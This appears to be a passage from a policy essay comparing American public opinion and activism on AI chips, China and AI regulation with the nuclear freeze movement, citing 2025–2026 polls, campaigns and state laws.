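Americans are firmer about chips than about China. American Compass' *AI and China Survey* (2026) used YouGov interviews with 1,000 people in May. In June, AIPI (2026), which also favours AI regulation, asked about the MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking machines.

| Position | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
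|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell China no AI chips (American Compass) | 58% | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| Sell China only less advanced AI chips (American Compass) | 33% | 38% | 35% | 29% |
| Support the MATCH Act (AIPI) | 63% | 59% | 50% | 77% |

Both organisations were promoting a view. American Compass wants a complete ban, but it gave people arguments on both sides before asking their opinion. AIPI described the MATCH Act as making foreign companies follow the same rules as American ones, which makes it sound fair. Even so, only 9 per cent of respondents in the YouGov survey would sell China the most advanced chips, so a president who offered them to Xi would have little public support.

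The same survey found that 66 per cent wanted Trump to seek a deal in Beijing that would increase economic cooperation, while 12 per cent wanted a hard line. At least 24 per cent of the sample therefore wanted both a complete chip ban and more economic cooperation. Similarly, many people in 1979 distrusted Moscow but still wanted an arms agreement.

Opinion of China has recently improved, whereas opinion of the Soviet Union worsened during the later 1970s. On a scale from 0 to 100, Americans rated China at 26 in 2024 and 39 in July 2026, according to Kafura, and 57 per cent now favour cooperation with China. In the Reagan National Defense Survey, conducted in November, 36 per cent named China as the greatest threat to the United States, down from 48 per cent a year earlier, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*.

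A crisis over Taiwan could reverse this, much as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan hardened American opinion of Moscow. Seven in ten respondents to the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) said it was important for the American military to defend Taiwan. But in a July Chicago Council poll, only 38 per cent favoured using American troops if China invaded. The wording probably explains much of the difference, and either side in a debate could quote the figure it preferred.

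In a Brookings Institution survey, Americans across the political spectrum agreed on avoiding war with China. Democrats preferred cooperation, while Republicans wanted to keep the American advantage, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026). Talks meant to prevent accidents could satisfy both groups, but a limit that slowed American companies might divide them.

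### Petitions, protests and ballots

The freeze campaign had a single demand that fitted in a sentence, while AI campaigners have several. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a letter asking companies to pause work on the most powerful models for six months. Its 2025 statement, with more than 100,000 signatures, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. PauseAI, a protest network founded in 2023, wants an international treaty. Its early demonstrations drew dozens or hundreds of people, while the freeze rally in New York drew nearly a million.

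Opponents of data centres come closest to matching the freeze movement's local organisation. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states in a 2025 report. Many object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills, and they can win at a town meeting or planning hearing. But stopping a data centre in Virginia limits only American computing. Each win makes it easier for hawks to argue that the United States is restraining itself while China builds.

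Campaigners could still copy the ballot strategy of 1982, when ten states voted on a nuclear freeze. About half the states let citizens put a proposal on the ballot by petition. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, backed a proposed California ballot measure on children's use of AI. A state vote on an agreement with Beijing would be only advisory, as the freeze votes were.

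US states can regulate AI companies, but they never had comparable power over missiles. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Campaigners who can win binding state rules have less reason to concentrate on a treaty than nuclear freeze activists had. They also face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group on the other side.
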